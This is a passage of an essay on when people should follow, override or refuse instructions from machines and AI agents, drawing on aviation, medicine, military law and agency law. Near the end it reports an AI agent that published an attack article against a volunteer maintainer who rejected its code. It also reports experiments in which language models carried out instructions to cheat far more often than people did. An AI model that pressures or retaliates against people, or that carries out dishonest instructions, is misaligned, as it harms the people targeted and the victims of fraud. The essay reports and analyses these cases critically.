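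Now suppose that following a wrong instruction does five times as much harm as overriding a correct one. Strict compliance does 100 × 5 = 500 units of harm, while free override does 40 × 5 + 240 = 440. Free override is less harmful in this case, although the operators are no better at judging than before.

In general, let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the machine is right, *c* the share of its errors that operators reject, and *w* the share of its correct instructions that they reject. Let *R* be the cost of following a wrong instruction divided by the cost of overriding a correct one. Free override is better than strict compliance when

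*R* × *c* × (1 − *p*) > *w* × *p*.

The left side is the harm that good overrides prevent, and the right side is the harm that bad ones cause. In the example, operators make four bad overrides for every good one, so free override is better only if *R* is above 4. If the machine were right in 990 of the 1,000 disagreements and operators judged as before, they would make 264 bad overrides and 6 good ones, so free override would be better only if *R* were above 44.

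For TCAS, *R* is usually far below 1. Following an unnecessary advisory typically wastes some fuel and takes the aircraft off its assigned altitude for a minute, while rejecting a necessary one may kill everyone on two aircraft. For the porter sorting vaccines, *R* is about 1, since either mistake spoils a pallet.

An organisation can also allow overrides only for particular faults. Suppose the operators in the example must point to a listed sign of failure, such as a broken sensor, before overriding, and that they reject 40 wrong instructions and 40 correct ones. They still follow 60 wrong instructions, so they make 100 errors, the same as under strict compliance. But if following a wrong instruction does five times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the total harm is 60 × 5 + 40 = 340, which is lower than under either of the other policies. The aviation rule has this form, because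 it allows pilots to refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft but not one that merely seems unnecessary.

### Petrov and the missile warning

The most famous example of someone rightly distrusting a machine is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose story David Hoffman tells in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre outside Moscow in September 1983 when its computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, radar had not confirmed the launches, and he did not fully trust the new system. Its satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missiles.

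Petrov could not have launched a missile himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning even if he had passed it on as genuine. The condition for override still helps explain why his decision was a good one. *R* was very large, because acting on a false warning could have started a nuclear war. Dismissing a true one would also have been terrible, but the attack would already have been under way, and the Soviet Union could probably still have retaliated.

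The warning was also more likely to be wrong than the quality of the equipment might suggest. Suppose a system detects every real attack and gives one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of an attack is 1% a year. Over a thousand years, it would give about 100 false alarms and 10 true ones. These numbers are invented, but no warning of a nuclear missile attack has yet been true.

Petrov's case doesn't show that officers' hunches are generally more reliable than machines, since he is famous partly because he turned out to be right. His knowledge of how a country would begin a nuclear war also gave him a reason, independent of the satellites, to doubt their warning. The controller's instruction seemed to give the Tupolev's captain an independent reason to doubt TCAS, but the controller did not know what instructions either crew had received from it.

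### Doctors and AI advice

Doctors rarely have to decide within 36 seconds, and they can often order another test or ask a colleague. They are usually free to reject what an AI system recommends. Whether this freedom protects patients depends on how well doctors recognise the system's mistakes.

One danger is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to act on a wrong output or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82%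 and 45%. A hospital that relies on its radiologists to catch the system's errors may therefore miss many of them.

Doctors can also give AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) found that giving radiologists an AI system's predictions did not make them more accurate on average, although the system was more accurate than most of them. Doctors can follow wrong advice and ignore good advice, so simply telling them to trust the machine more, or less, would reduce one error but increase the other.

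The law may push them in one direction. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how potential jurors would judge a doctor who accepted or rejected AI advice. They gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories. According to Healthcare IT News, an AI system recommended a standard or non-standard drug dose, the doctor accepted or rejected it, and the patient came to harm in every story. Participants then assessed the doctor's decision against what most doctors, and a reasonable doctor, would have done.

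Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that doctors who accepted an AI's advice to provide standard care faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. It also reports that rejecting advice to provide non-standard care, and providing standard care instead, gave no similar protection. Lawyers had worried that doctors would avoid useful but unusual AI advice for fear of being sued, and these results suggest that the fear may be exaggerated.

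The study's participants each read a short story alone, but real jurors hear expert witnesses, argue with one another, and get instructions on the law from a judge. The study also measured only how people would assign blame. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer says that doctors who strongly believe the AI is wrong should still not follow it, because they could prevent harm.

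Newer work shows that a machine's correct warning can count against a doctor who overrode it. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave participants cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had spotted the problem than if it had missed it too. Telling participants how often the system was wrong tended to help the radiologist.

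This gives doctors more reason to accept an AI's warning than to override it. A patient harmed after a bad override may sue, and the warning will be in the record, but a patient protected by a good override may never hear about it. If doctors respond by accepting every warning, patients will get more unnecessary scans and biopsies. The hospital would then have strict compliance in practice, though nobody had worked out whether that was better than allowing overrides.

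### When to require compliance

TCAS has several features that make a rule of compliance reasonable, and the other cases show what goes wrong without them.

Someone must have tested the system in conditions like those in which people will use it. Petrov's satellites were new, and he had good reason to think they still had faults. The task must also be narrow enough for the tests to cover the instructions people receive. TCAS only tells crews how to climb or descend, and engineers can simulate a very large number of encounters between aircraft.

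People should follow the machine only when they have no time to consult anyone. If the operators in the invented example could take each disagreement to someone who was nearly always right, they would do better than if they always complied or were free to override the machine. But consultation has to be quick enough to be worth the delay. A crew that discussed an advisory with the controller would use up the seconds it had to avoid the other aircraft.

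The organisation must know how often the system fails, and in particular how often it is wrong when people disagree with it, which can't be worked out from overall accuracy alone. Suppose a program gives 100,000 instructions, 99% of them are right, and operators object to 1,000. If they object mostly to the 1,000 wrong ones, the program is wrong in most disagreements, and forcing operators to comply would be a bad policy. The organisation also needs some idea of how much harm each kind of mistake does. People shouldn't be held to strict compliance if the system's rare errors are catastrophic and they can recognise them, even if the system is well tested and its failure rate is known.

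Finally, an institution must answer for the rule. It has to train people, investigate failures, change the rule when it proves wrong, and support those who obeyed it in good faith. After Überlingen, the BFU could identify who had written the contradictory guidance and ask them to correct it. It also recommended that TCAS send its advisories automatically to controllers, so that they would not have to rely on a busy crew to report them. Pilots who follow TCAS today rely on this work, even though they can't check the software themselves.

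A general-purpose AI agent does not meet these conditions merely because it is capable. The same agent may schedule deliveries and interpret safety regulations, and its accuracy at one task is weak evidence of its accuracy at the other. Its developer may also replace the underlying model, which makes earlier failure rates a less reliable guide. People also often have time to ask someone. For example, a porter who gets an on-screen instruction to clear a corridor for next week's inspection can call his supervisor.

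A company could restrict an AI agent to one task and test it on that task. If the agent only assigned forklifts to aisles in a warehouse, the company could measure how often the routes conflicted, check what happened when drivers departed from them, and require drivers to follow them unless they saw an obstruction. The company would then be accountable for that rule. Drivers would not have the same reason to follow the agent if it told them how much weight a damaged shelf could hold, because nobody had tested it on shelves.

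Laws on AI in public bodies often take the opposite approach and give officials a power to override. This is sensible when officials have time to decide and information that the system lacks, but it would be dangerous in a cockpit with 36 seconds left. People should remain free to override most instructions from a general-purpose agent, but they shouldn't do so whenever they feel doubtful, since the operators in the example were wrong in four out of five overrides.

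## When people should refuse

The operators in that example overrode the machine because they thought it had made a mistake. People may also refuse an instruction because carrying it out would be wrong, even if the machine is working as its owner intended. The law on this kind of refusal is most developed for soldiers, who have to obey quickly and may be ordered to kill.

### What the law expects of soldiers

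In June 1918 a German submarine sank the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle*, and the submarine's commander, Helmut Patzig, then ordered an attack on survivors in the lifeboats. A German court convicted two of his officers in 1921. Articles of War's *Superior Orders and the International Criminal Court* quotes the judges' reasoning. As naval officers, the two men knew that nobody may kill defenceless people, and they had learned the facts by questioning the people in the boats, so they should have refused the order.

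After the Second World War, the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal ruled out obedience as a defence, though judges could reduce a sentence because of it. In 1950 the UN's International Law Commission restated the tribunal's law as a set of principles. Under Principle IV, someone who acted on the order of a government or a superior is still responsible, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". Vallini's *Guidance orders, coercive orders* (2026) connects this proviso with duress, which the International Criminal Court (ICC) now treats as a separate defence. Armed Groups and International Law's *The Defences of Duress and Mistake of Law* (2025) explains that the accused must have faced an imminent threat of death or serious injury, responded in a necessary and reasonable way, and caused no greater harm than he was trying to avoid. A porter who would lose a shift for refusing would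 not meet this standard.

Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the ICC, covers orders that come without such a threat. *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* reproduces the text. An order relieves a person of responsibility only if he was legally obliged to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence mainly concerns war crimes.

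An order is manifestly illegal if an ordinary person would recognise it as unlawful without legal advice. The District Court of Jerusalem, which tried Adolf Eichmann, compared this kind of illegality to a black flag flying above the order. The order to attack the lifeboats is a clear example. By contrast, Vallini reports that an American tribunal in 1948 essentially acquitted German commanders who had used prisoners of war to build fortifications, because the law on this was unclear. The test also depends on the person's position, so a general has less excuse than a frightened recruit for failing to see that an order is criminal.

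Countries word the test differently. Belgian law, as excerpted in the University of Nottingham's *Manifestly unlawful order*, does not excuse obedience if the order could clearly have entailed one of the listed crimes. Australia's military discipline law protects someone who obeyed an unlawful order only if he did not know it was unlawful and could not reasonably have been expected to know. A careless soldier might therefore lose that protection even if the order was not obviously unlawful.

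Vallini stresses that article 33 excuses only the person who obeyed. The act is still a crime, and the superior who ordered it is still guilty. A soldier who suspects that an order is unlawful, but isn't sure, could therefore obey it, escape punishment, and still have done something terrible. The article covers when a court might excuse him, but not when he ought to refuse.

### Whether software can give an order

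In 2024 the ICC ruled on superior orders for the first time, in the case of Al Hassan, a member of the armed group that had controlled Timbuktu. According to Vallini, the judges defined an order as an explicit or implied demand, spoken or written, addressed to a person or group. A message on a screen could meet that definition, but article 33 also requires the order to come from a government or a superior.

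Software is probably not a superior. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* points out that the law on commanders' responsibility for their subordinates assumes a relationship between individuals. The article is about whether a weapon can be a subordinate, but the same reasoning suggests that a program can't be a superior. The ICC tries only human beings, and under its statute a superior who orders a crime takes part in it. It would be odd to treat a program as a superior when no court could try it for the order.

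A program also doesn't create a legal obligation to obey by displaying a command. Such an obligation normally comes from a country's law, although the Al Hassan judges implicitly accepted that an armed group could impose one. Fin-Jasper Langmack approves of this in Articles of War's *Superior Orders*, because the group acted as a government and severely punished people who broke its "law". If a program's operators punish people who disobey it, any obligation comes from the operators, and only if they run something like a government or an army.

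Vallini describes an Italian case that shows the risk of obeying someone who has no authority. The captain of a civilian ship rescued 101 people from a makeshift boat, and a man who called himself a Libyan customs officer ordered him to take them into Libyan waters and hand them over to patrol boats. The captain obeyed instead of contacting the proper authorities, and the Italian courts convicted him. A captain who followed the same instruction from an untraceable AI agent would be unlikely to fare better.

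If a program recommends a strike on a building and a captain tells her gunner to carry it out, the order is hers, and Article 33 applies as it would if she had thought of the target herself. She can also adopt recommendations in advance by ordering the gunner to strike whatever the program marks. That order might be unlawful, because the laws of war require whoever plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. If no commander adopts the recommendation, a gunner who fires can't claim to have been following a superior's order. He might still have a defence of mistake of fact, for example if the program had labelled an ambulance as a missile launcher and he believed it.

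When a commander adopts an AI system's recommendation as an order, the gunner's legal position is clearer, but he is no better able to see whether the order is unlawful. Patzig's officers could see the lifeboats, but a gunner who receives coordinates may know nothing about who is there, so even a very unlawful order may not be manifestly unlawful to him. Walker-Munro (2023), in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, says that soldiers may presume an order lawful if it shows no clear illegality and the superior is acting within her professional competence. He also thinks that soldiers should learn how any autonomous system involved reaches its recommendations, and that commanders must take reasonable steps to check those recommendations before giving orders. A system that has been reliable in the past can still be wrong. But checks take time, and according to The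 Cove, an Australian Army website, published Australian doctrine doesn't yet set a standard for a commander who has less than 90 seconds to act on an AI's recommendation.

### Why an unaccountable source deserves less trust

Armies could not function if soldiers investigated every order. At the Nuremberg trial of the Einsatzgruppen, the SS units that shot Jews and others in occupied eastern Europe, even the prosecution accepted that subordinates may normally assume their orders are lawful. This assumption is reasonable partly because a superior has usually thought about the order, may know things the soldier doesn't, and expects to face questions if it goes wrong.

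People have less reason to trust an instruction that nobody considered and nobody will answer for. Unless something else makes it trustworthy, they should need less evidence of wrongdoing before refusing it.

Suppose that 1% of the instructions locksmiths get from managers are wrongful, compared with 10% of those from agents that nobody answers for. Suppose also that half of the wrongful instructions and 5% of the proper ones look odd. Of 10,000 instructions from managers, 545 look odd, and 50 of those (about 9%) are wrongful. Of 10,000 from the agents, 950 look odd, and 500 of those (about 53%) are wrongful. A locksmith who refuses whenever he thinks the chance of wrongdoing is at least 25% should follow an odd-looking instruction from a manager but refuse the same instruction from an agent.

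The numbers are invented, and accountability affects more than the chance of wrongdoing. Obeying a wrongful instruction is worse for the victim if nobody will repair the harm. Refusing may also be easier to justify, because on the delegated view an instruction with no one behind it creates no duty to obey.

A well-tested machine can deserve more trust than a person who will answer for his mistakes. If only one in 1,000 of the agents' instructions were wrongful, about 1% of the odd-looking ones would be wrongful, and the locksmith should trust the agents more than the managers. For the same reason, pilots should follow their collision warning system. Good test results can take the place of accountability as a source of trust, but only if the tests measured the right thing. A program that correctly identifies trucks 99% of the time may never have been tested on whether attacking them would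 be lawful.

Refusal can also do harm. Walker-Munro gives the example of civilians drowning in a flooded river because people wrongly relied on a machine's recommendation, but civilians could also drown because a rescue crew refused a correct one. The crew therefore shouldn't assume that refusing is safe. If the machine sends them to a particular street and they have no better information, they should probably go, whether or not anyone can be held accountable for the machine.

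A more troubling objection is that relying on someone else's accountability may make people obey bad orders. Vallini describes how people who carry out atrocities shift responsibility to whoever gave the order, and feel relief. If accountability makes people trust orders, it may also make it easier for them to shift responsibility. A worker who gets a strange instruction from software might think harder about it than if his boss had signed it, because he would have nobody else to blame.

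This objection shows that the argument must be limited. A superior's accountability for an order is evidence that she took care over it, but it doesn't transfer the subordinate's responsibility to her. That evidence can help a subordinate judge a doubtful order, but not an order to shoot at lifeboats. It is also weak when the superior barely looked at what she approved. A commander who accepts a program's recommendation within seconds may have to answer for it, but her approval gives the gunner little reason to think anyone considered it properly.

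### Boxes, a lock and a truck

How much the argument matters depends on the stakes. Suppose the porter gets a message from an agent he can't trace, telling him to move some light boxes out of a corridor. He has no duty to move them, but he has little reason to refuse, since he can easily put them back and the corridor may be a fire exit. Any suspicion he has about the sender should affect how he treats the next message more than whether he moves the boxes.

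Whether an instruction comes from someone who can be held to account matters most when the instruction is neither harmless nor clearly wrong. Suppose an AI agent that manages flats tells a locksmith to change the lock on flat 12 and says a court has approved the eviction. He may be helping to carry out a lawful decision, but if the claim is false, he will lock a family out of their home. If a human manager says she has seen the court order, the locksmith has some reason to believe her, because she could lose her job or be sued for lying. If the agent writes the same sentence, nobody may have looked at any document. He should refuse until he sees the order, because waiting would delay the landlord by a day or two, while a mistake would put a family on the street.

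In the third case, a targeting program tells a drone operator to fire on a truck, and no officer has adopted the recommendation. The operator should refuse because he can't undo the deaths, he couldn't claim to be following a superior's order, and perhaps nobody has considered who is in the truck. But the risk of severe harm isn't always a reason to refuse. If a ship's defence system tells a sailor to fire on an incoming missile, hesitation may kill the crew. He should follow the system if the navy has tested it for this purpose and his officers have ordered him to obey it.

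In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) give a reason for keeping the power to refuse even when the machine is right about the law. They accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons might follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. But those laws allow soldiers to kill enemy combatants and don't require it. Shany and Shereshevsky cite George Orwell, who wrote that during the Spanish Civil War he did not shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell was free to spare him, but a weapon that attacks every lawful target would have shot him.

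The same freedom lets soldiers act out of anger or cruelty, an objection to arguments from compassion that Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge. Orders also limit this freedom. Orwell describes no order to shoot that man, whereas the drone operator may have a legal duty to fire once his commander adopts the program's recommendation. Still, Orwell's example supports letting the operator decline while the message is only a recommendation, even if he can't find anything wrong with it.

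### Small steps in someone else's plan

An agent can divide a harmful plan into errands that look innocent. One worker photographs a front door, another notes when the lights go out, and a third delivers a parcel. Each errand may be lawful on its own, but together they may help someone commit a burglary or worse. Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong because one helped someone else commit it.

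Whether the worker with the camera is complicit depends partly on how much the photograph contributes. A picture of a famous shop adds almost nothing to what a burglar can find online, but a picture of the house where a woman is hiding from her former husband may be all he needs. Complicity also depends on what the worker knows. If he has no reason to suspect anything, someone has used him, and the plan is not his fault. If he has been told that the woman must not see him and avoids asking why because he wants the fee, he is less innocent.

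Vallini gives a military example of how a link to someone else's crime can change an ordinary task. A soldier has a lawful order to transport weapons to a certain place, and he leaves them there for mercenaries who will use them to massacre civilians. Moving weapons is a normal part of his work, but by leaving them for the mercenaries he helps them commit the massacre.

The law may give such helpers less protection than the people who carry out the crime. In Al Hassan, the ICC judges held that the defence of superior orders is available only to those who commit a crime, not to those who aid or otherwise contribute to it. Langmack objects that a soldier ordered to help faces the same dilemma, and may find it harder to recognise a crime if he is organising supplies far from where it happens. Vallini finds it paradoxical that someone who did less could be worse off. Until another court corrects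 the ruling, people who play a small part in an atrocity can't assume that an order will excuse them.

Workers may also say that refusing is pointless because somebody else will take the job. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who can take a job researching chemical and biological weapons. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only the results mattered, George should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning left out each person's special responsibility for what he himself does.

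Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) discusses the bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that any one airman made almost no difference to the destruction. Kutz holds that each airman still shares responsibility because he knowingly took part. His account doesn't condemn a worker whom an agent has deceived, but under it a worker who knows what the photograph is for can't excuse himself by pointing out that twenty others would have taken it.

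A reasonable rule is that a person must refuse to take a step if he knows it will materially help someone commit a serious wrong, and may refuse if he has good grounds to suspect it will, even if the step is lawful and he can't prove his suspicion. Requiring people to refuse whenever their work might help someone do wrong would be too strict, because it would rule out building roads, which bank robbers use to get away. The permission to refuse on suspicion is a moral one, and an employer might still punish him for using it. A legal right to refuse dangerous work might not protect him, because the danger is to somebody else.

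### People and machines asked to cheat

Refusal protects potential victims only if people actually refuse and whoever gave the instruction can't easily replace them with something that will comply. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 8,000 participants, on how people and machines respond to dishonest instructions.

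In the first two experiments, people saw ten die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When a machine reported for them and they had to write its rules, about 75% told it to report the rolls accurately. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. People were much more willing to cheat when they could set a goal without spelling out the cheating. A worker might likewise receive a dishonest instruction from an agent whose principal had asked only for higher profits.

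The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language telling a human or a machine how to report the rolls. Another 975 people carried out instructions of both kinds, without knowing which they had received. The language model GPT-4 also carried them out. The human agents could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money. In a further experiment, 869 people and several models declared someone else's earnings, on which a 35% tax went to the Red Cross.

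*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports how often people and a machine complied with instructions to cheat as much as possible. In the die-roll task, people complied 42% of the time and the machine 93%. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%.

When told to declare none of their income for tax, people and machines declared all of it equally often, in 35% of cases. But people declared part of it in 39% of cases, compared with only 4% for machines. Human reluctance therefore made the cheating in this task less extreme, but it did not make complete honesty more common.

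Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the instructions given to four models. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instruction. General reminders about fairness and integrity worked less well. But someone who wants a machine to cheat is unlikely to add such a ban, and a developer can't write a separate one for every possible kind of dishonesty.

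These results suggest that replacing people with machines could remove a safeguard, because each person who might refuse is another obstacle to wrongdoing. If a fraud needs three particular employees, and each independently complies 42% of the time, all three will comply only about 7% of the time. Three machines that each comply 93% of the time would all comply about 80% of the time, under the same assumption. Real colleagues influence one another, so the true figures would differ.

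The safeguard is much weaker when any willing person can do the task. If an agent on a marketplace for errands asks five people in turn, and each has a 42% chance of complying, the chance that at least one complies is also about 93%. Refusals would then help mainly by delaying the task, unless someone who refused also warned the marketplace or the intended victim.

The experiments don't show how often people would refuse in a real job. The human agents were in an online study, the sums were tiny, and nobody could fire them. They were also following instructions written by other people. Lanz and colleagues found that people follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor less closely than those from a human one. Refusals might therefore be more common when a machine gives the instruction, but Köbis and colleagues did not test this.

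The machine figures are also out of date. The researchers used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all released in 2023 or 2024, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable models. Newer models may refuse more often, but greater capability doesn't guarantee it. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the warnings. In a supplementary experiment, people who could choose an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest ones, whether human or machine. So even if most current models refuse to cheat, people who want to cheat may look for one that complies.

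## How to check an instruction and whom to ask

When an AI agent tells a locksmith to change the lock on flat 12, the locksmith may not know enough to obey or refuse. He first has to find out whether someone with the right to order the work authorized it. Merchants had the same problem long before software, whenever a stranger offered to buy goods in someone else's name. Courts settled these disputes with the law of agency, which determines when one person's words legally bind another.

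### Speaking for someone else

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the American rules, and DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes the basic doctrines as similar across common-law countries. An agency relationship arises when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control. The agent has actual authority to do something if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants him to do it.

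Principals rarely spell everything out, so actual authority includes whatever the agent can reasonably infer. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a boss who tells her assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. She picks up the phone before the assistant can ask how. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had implied authority to choose FedEx, because the document was urgent and the boss hadn't said how to send it. Few people would think that authority extended to chartering a helicopter.

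Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for a principal, and the belief is traceable to something the principal did. It protects outsiders, who usually can't see what passed between principal and agent. DeMott illustrates its limits with *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006). Albert Arillotta e-mailed a railway company to buy old railcars for scrap, using an address at Recovery Express, a firm that let him share its office. He took the railcars and paid with a cheque for $115,757.36, which bounced. The railway sued Recovery Express and lost. The address showed that he had some connection with the firm, but not that he had authority to buy on its behalf, since the court pointed out that even a night watchman might have a company address.

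The doctrine can also work against the principal. In a 1917 case, an agent hired singers for Thomas Edison's record company. The company had told him to promise them only a share of the takings, but he promised ordinary fees. The singers knew nothing of the restriction and had no reason to suspect it, so the company had to pay.

Both cases are useful to a porter. If his employer installed the screens and told everyone to follow them, he can reasonably rely on an ordinary instruction that appears there, even if the company has privately told its supplier that the program must not assign heavy lifting. But if a text from an unknown number names the company, he has only the sender's word that the sender is connected to it, just as the railway had only Arillotta's word that he could buy railcars for the firm.

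An agent must act within his authority, or mandate, and may appoint someone else to do part of the job only if his authority allows it. His actual authority ends when he learns that his principal has died, but his apparent authority can last until outsiders no longer have good reason to believe he still has actual authority.

Software has no authority of its own under these rules. Section 1.04 of the Restatement defines a person as an individual, an organisation, a government or another entity that can hold rights and owe duties. A computer program is none of these, so it can't be a principal or an agent. DeMott compares it to a typewriter or a fax machine. An employer may escape liability when an employee goes off on what lawyers call a frolic of his own, but a program's user doesn't have this excuse, even if the program malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw.

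The porter, however, is legally an agent, because he works under his employer's control. He must comply with lawful instructions from the employer and the people it designates. The employer can't designate a program, because a program isn't a person, so an instruction on the porter's screen binds him only if it counts as the employer's own instruction, sent through a tool. This fits the delegated view of authority.

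DeMott wrote about programs that worked within fixed constraints. Desai and Riedl think that agency law doesn't fit today's AI agents directly, and treat it as a list of problems for engineers to solve. They rely partly on the interfaces programs use to send each other requests. A shop's interface, for example, can reject a purchase that an agent isn't allowed to make. Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Either way, a message to a porter can reach him without passing through an interface that rejects unauthorised orders, so he has to reject them himself.

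### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied in time, but the airline refused the reduced fare.

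In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another because they had no reason to know that one was more accurate. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

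Rivers found that Air Canada had been negligent in giving a customer misleading information, and he didn't rely on agency law. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal is not a court, so other judges may decide differently. Moffatt also knew which company ran the website, whereas a person who gets a message from an unfamiliar agent may have no company to sue. The decision still supports the view that a company that chooses to speak to people through a machine on its own official channel should check what the machine tells them, because it can do so once for everyone.

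### Three things to establish

The locksmith needs to know who the principal is, whether the agent may give this instruction on the principal's behalf, and whether the principal could lawfully give it himself.

Suppose the agent asking the locksmith to change the lock on flat 12 claims to act for the landlord. It might be working for the tenant's former husband, who wants to get in. It might work for the landlord but have authority only to arrange repairs. Or the landlord might have told it to change the lock although no court has approved the eviction. Even if the locksmith confirmed the landlord's identity, changing the lock could still unlawfully shut a family out.

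He doesn't have to answer these questions in order. If the law requires a court order and there isn't one, he can refuse without finding out who sent the message. But if the instruction would be lawful coming from the right person, as most payments would be, whether he should follow it depends on who sent it.

Technical systems for identifying agents may eventually make the first two questions easier to answer. Zhu and Cai conclude that the main protocols now connecting agents to tools and to one another help them work together but do not establish trustworthy delegation. An agent can therefore contact the locksmith through a working system without giving him any proof that the landlord wants the lock changed.

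### What to do, step by step

The first step is to pause, unless delay is dangerous, as it is for a pilot whose collision warning system tells him to climb. Fraudsters try to prevent a pause by making the request seem urgent or secret. In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer, asking for a secret transaction. According to Fortune (2024), he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. He joined a video conference with people who appeared to be the finance chief and other colleagues, but Hong Kong Free Press (2024), citing a police briefing, reported that everyone else on the call was fake.

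The employee then sent HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to the fraudsters. The South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* describes 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week. A pause during that week would have saved some of the money.

The second step is to confirm the instruction through a separate channel, using contact details that the recipient already had. A video call seemed to confirm the message that Arup's employee had received, but the fraudsters had invited him to the call. Unlike Abraham, he had someone he could telephone to check. Staff discovered the fraud only when they contacted headquarters, according to the Macao Government's *Beware of Artificial Intelligence Scam*.

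The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator, says the police believed the fraudsters had made the video in advance from public recordings of the officer. Nobody on the call interacted with the employee. The fraudsters made an excuse to end the call and sent further payment instructions by instant message. Police advise people to ask a caller to turn their head and to watch for distortions. That would probably have exposed a recording, but software that alters a live person's face might pass the test. IFEC (2025), Hong Kong's investor education body, also passes on police advice to agree on a secret code word beforehand. A code word or a call to a known number works however good the imitation is, as long as the fraudster hasn't learned the word or taken over the phone.

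The third step is to ask for reasons. This should usually come after confirming who sent the instruction, because a fraudster can invent reasons and a language model can produce plausible ones for almost anything. Reasons are most useful when they include something the recipient can check. For example, if the locksmith is given a case number along with the claim that a court approved the eviction, he can call the court to confirm it.

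If the porter still has doubts, he should refer the instruction to a named person with the authority to confirm, change or cancel it. A shared inbox is a poor substitute, because everyone who reads it can assume that somebody else will reply. The named person also needs access to the facts, since a duty manager who can see only the message the porter received can't tell him much more.

He should also record what the message asked for, when it arrived, whom he consulted and what they answered. It's wise to save a copy of the message before taking the other steps, since whoever controls the sender may be able to edit or delete it. The record can protect him later if his employer denies having given the instruction. It can also help someone else notice if twelve locksmiths got the same message.

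The last step is to report the instruction outside the organisation, for example to a regulator or the police, when the people inside can't or won't deal with a serious problem. A person should go straight to this step if someone is in immediate danger or if he suspects the named person. A worker who realises that an agent has sent him to photograph the house of a woman in hiding should call the police before he fills in any form.

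### When nobody can be found

If these steps do not identify a principal, the recipient should treat the message as information from a stranger. He may still have reasons of his own to do what it asks, as with the boxes in the corridor, but he should not do anything costly, harmful or hard to undo on the message's authority, such as paying money or handing over a password. A porter can also take the message to his supervisor. If she decides to give the instruction herself, she becomes its principal and is accountable for it.

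Sometimes an agent won't accept a refusal. In February 2026, an agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer at Matplotlib, in an article. Shambaugh had the authority to decide what went into the library and was not under the agent's orders, but the agent was trying to get him to accept its code. Its reply to the rejection included the line "Judge the code, not the coder." The code was for a task marked as suitable for beginners (Willison, 2026), and the project required a human to be involved in new contributions, partly to spare its volunteers work.

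In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to the agent's own article. The agent's anonymous operator later denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI.

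The answer greatly affects how much blame the operator deserves, but Shambaugh could refuse without knowing it, because the project's rule applied whether the sender was an agent acting alone or a person hiding behind one. He later asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub, the website that hosted the project, to keep the agent's account as a public record. By then the operator had left the agent running for six days after the article appeared.

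### Pressure from people who don't exist

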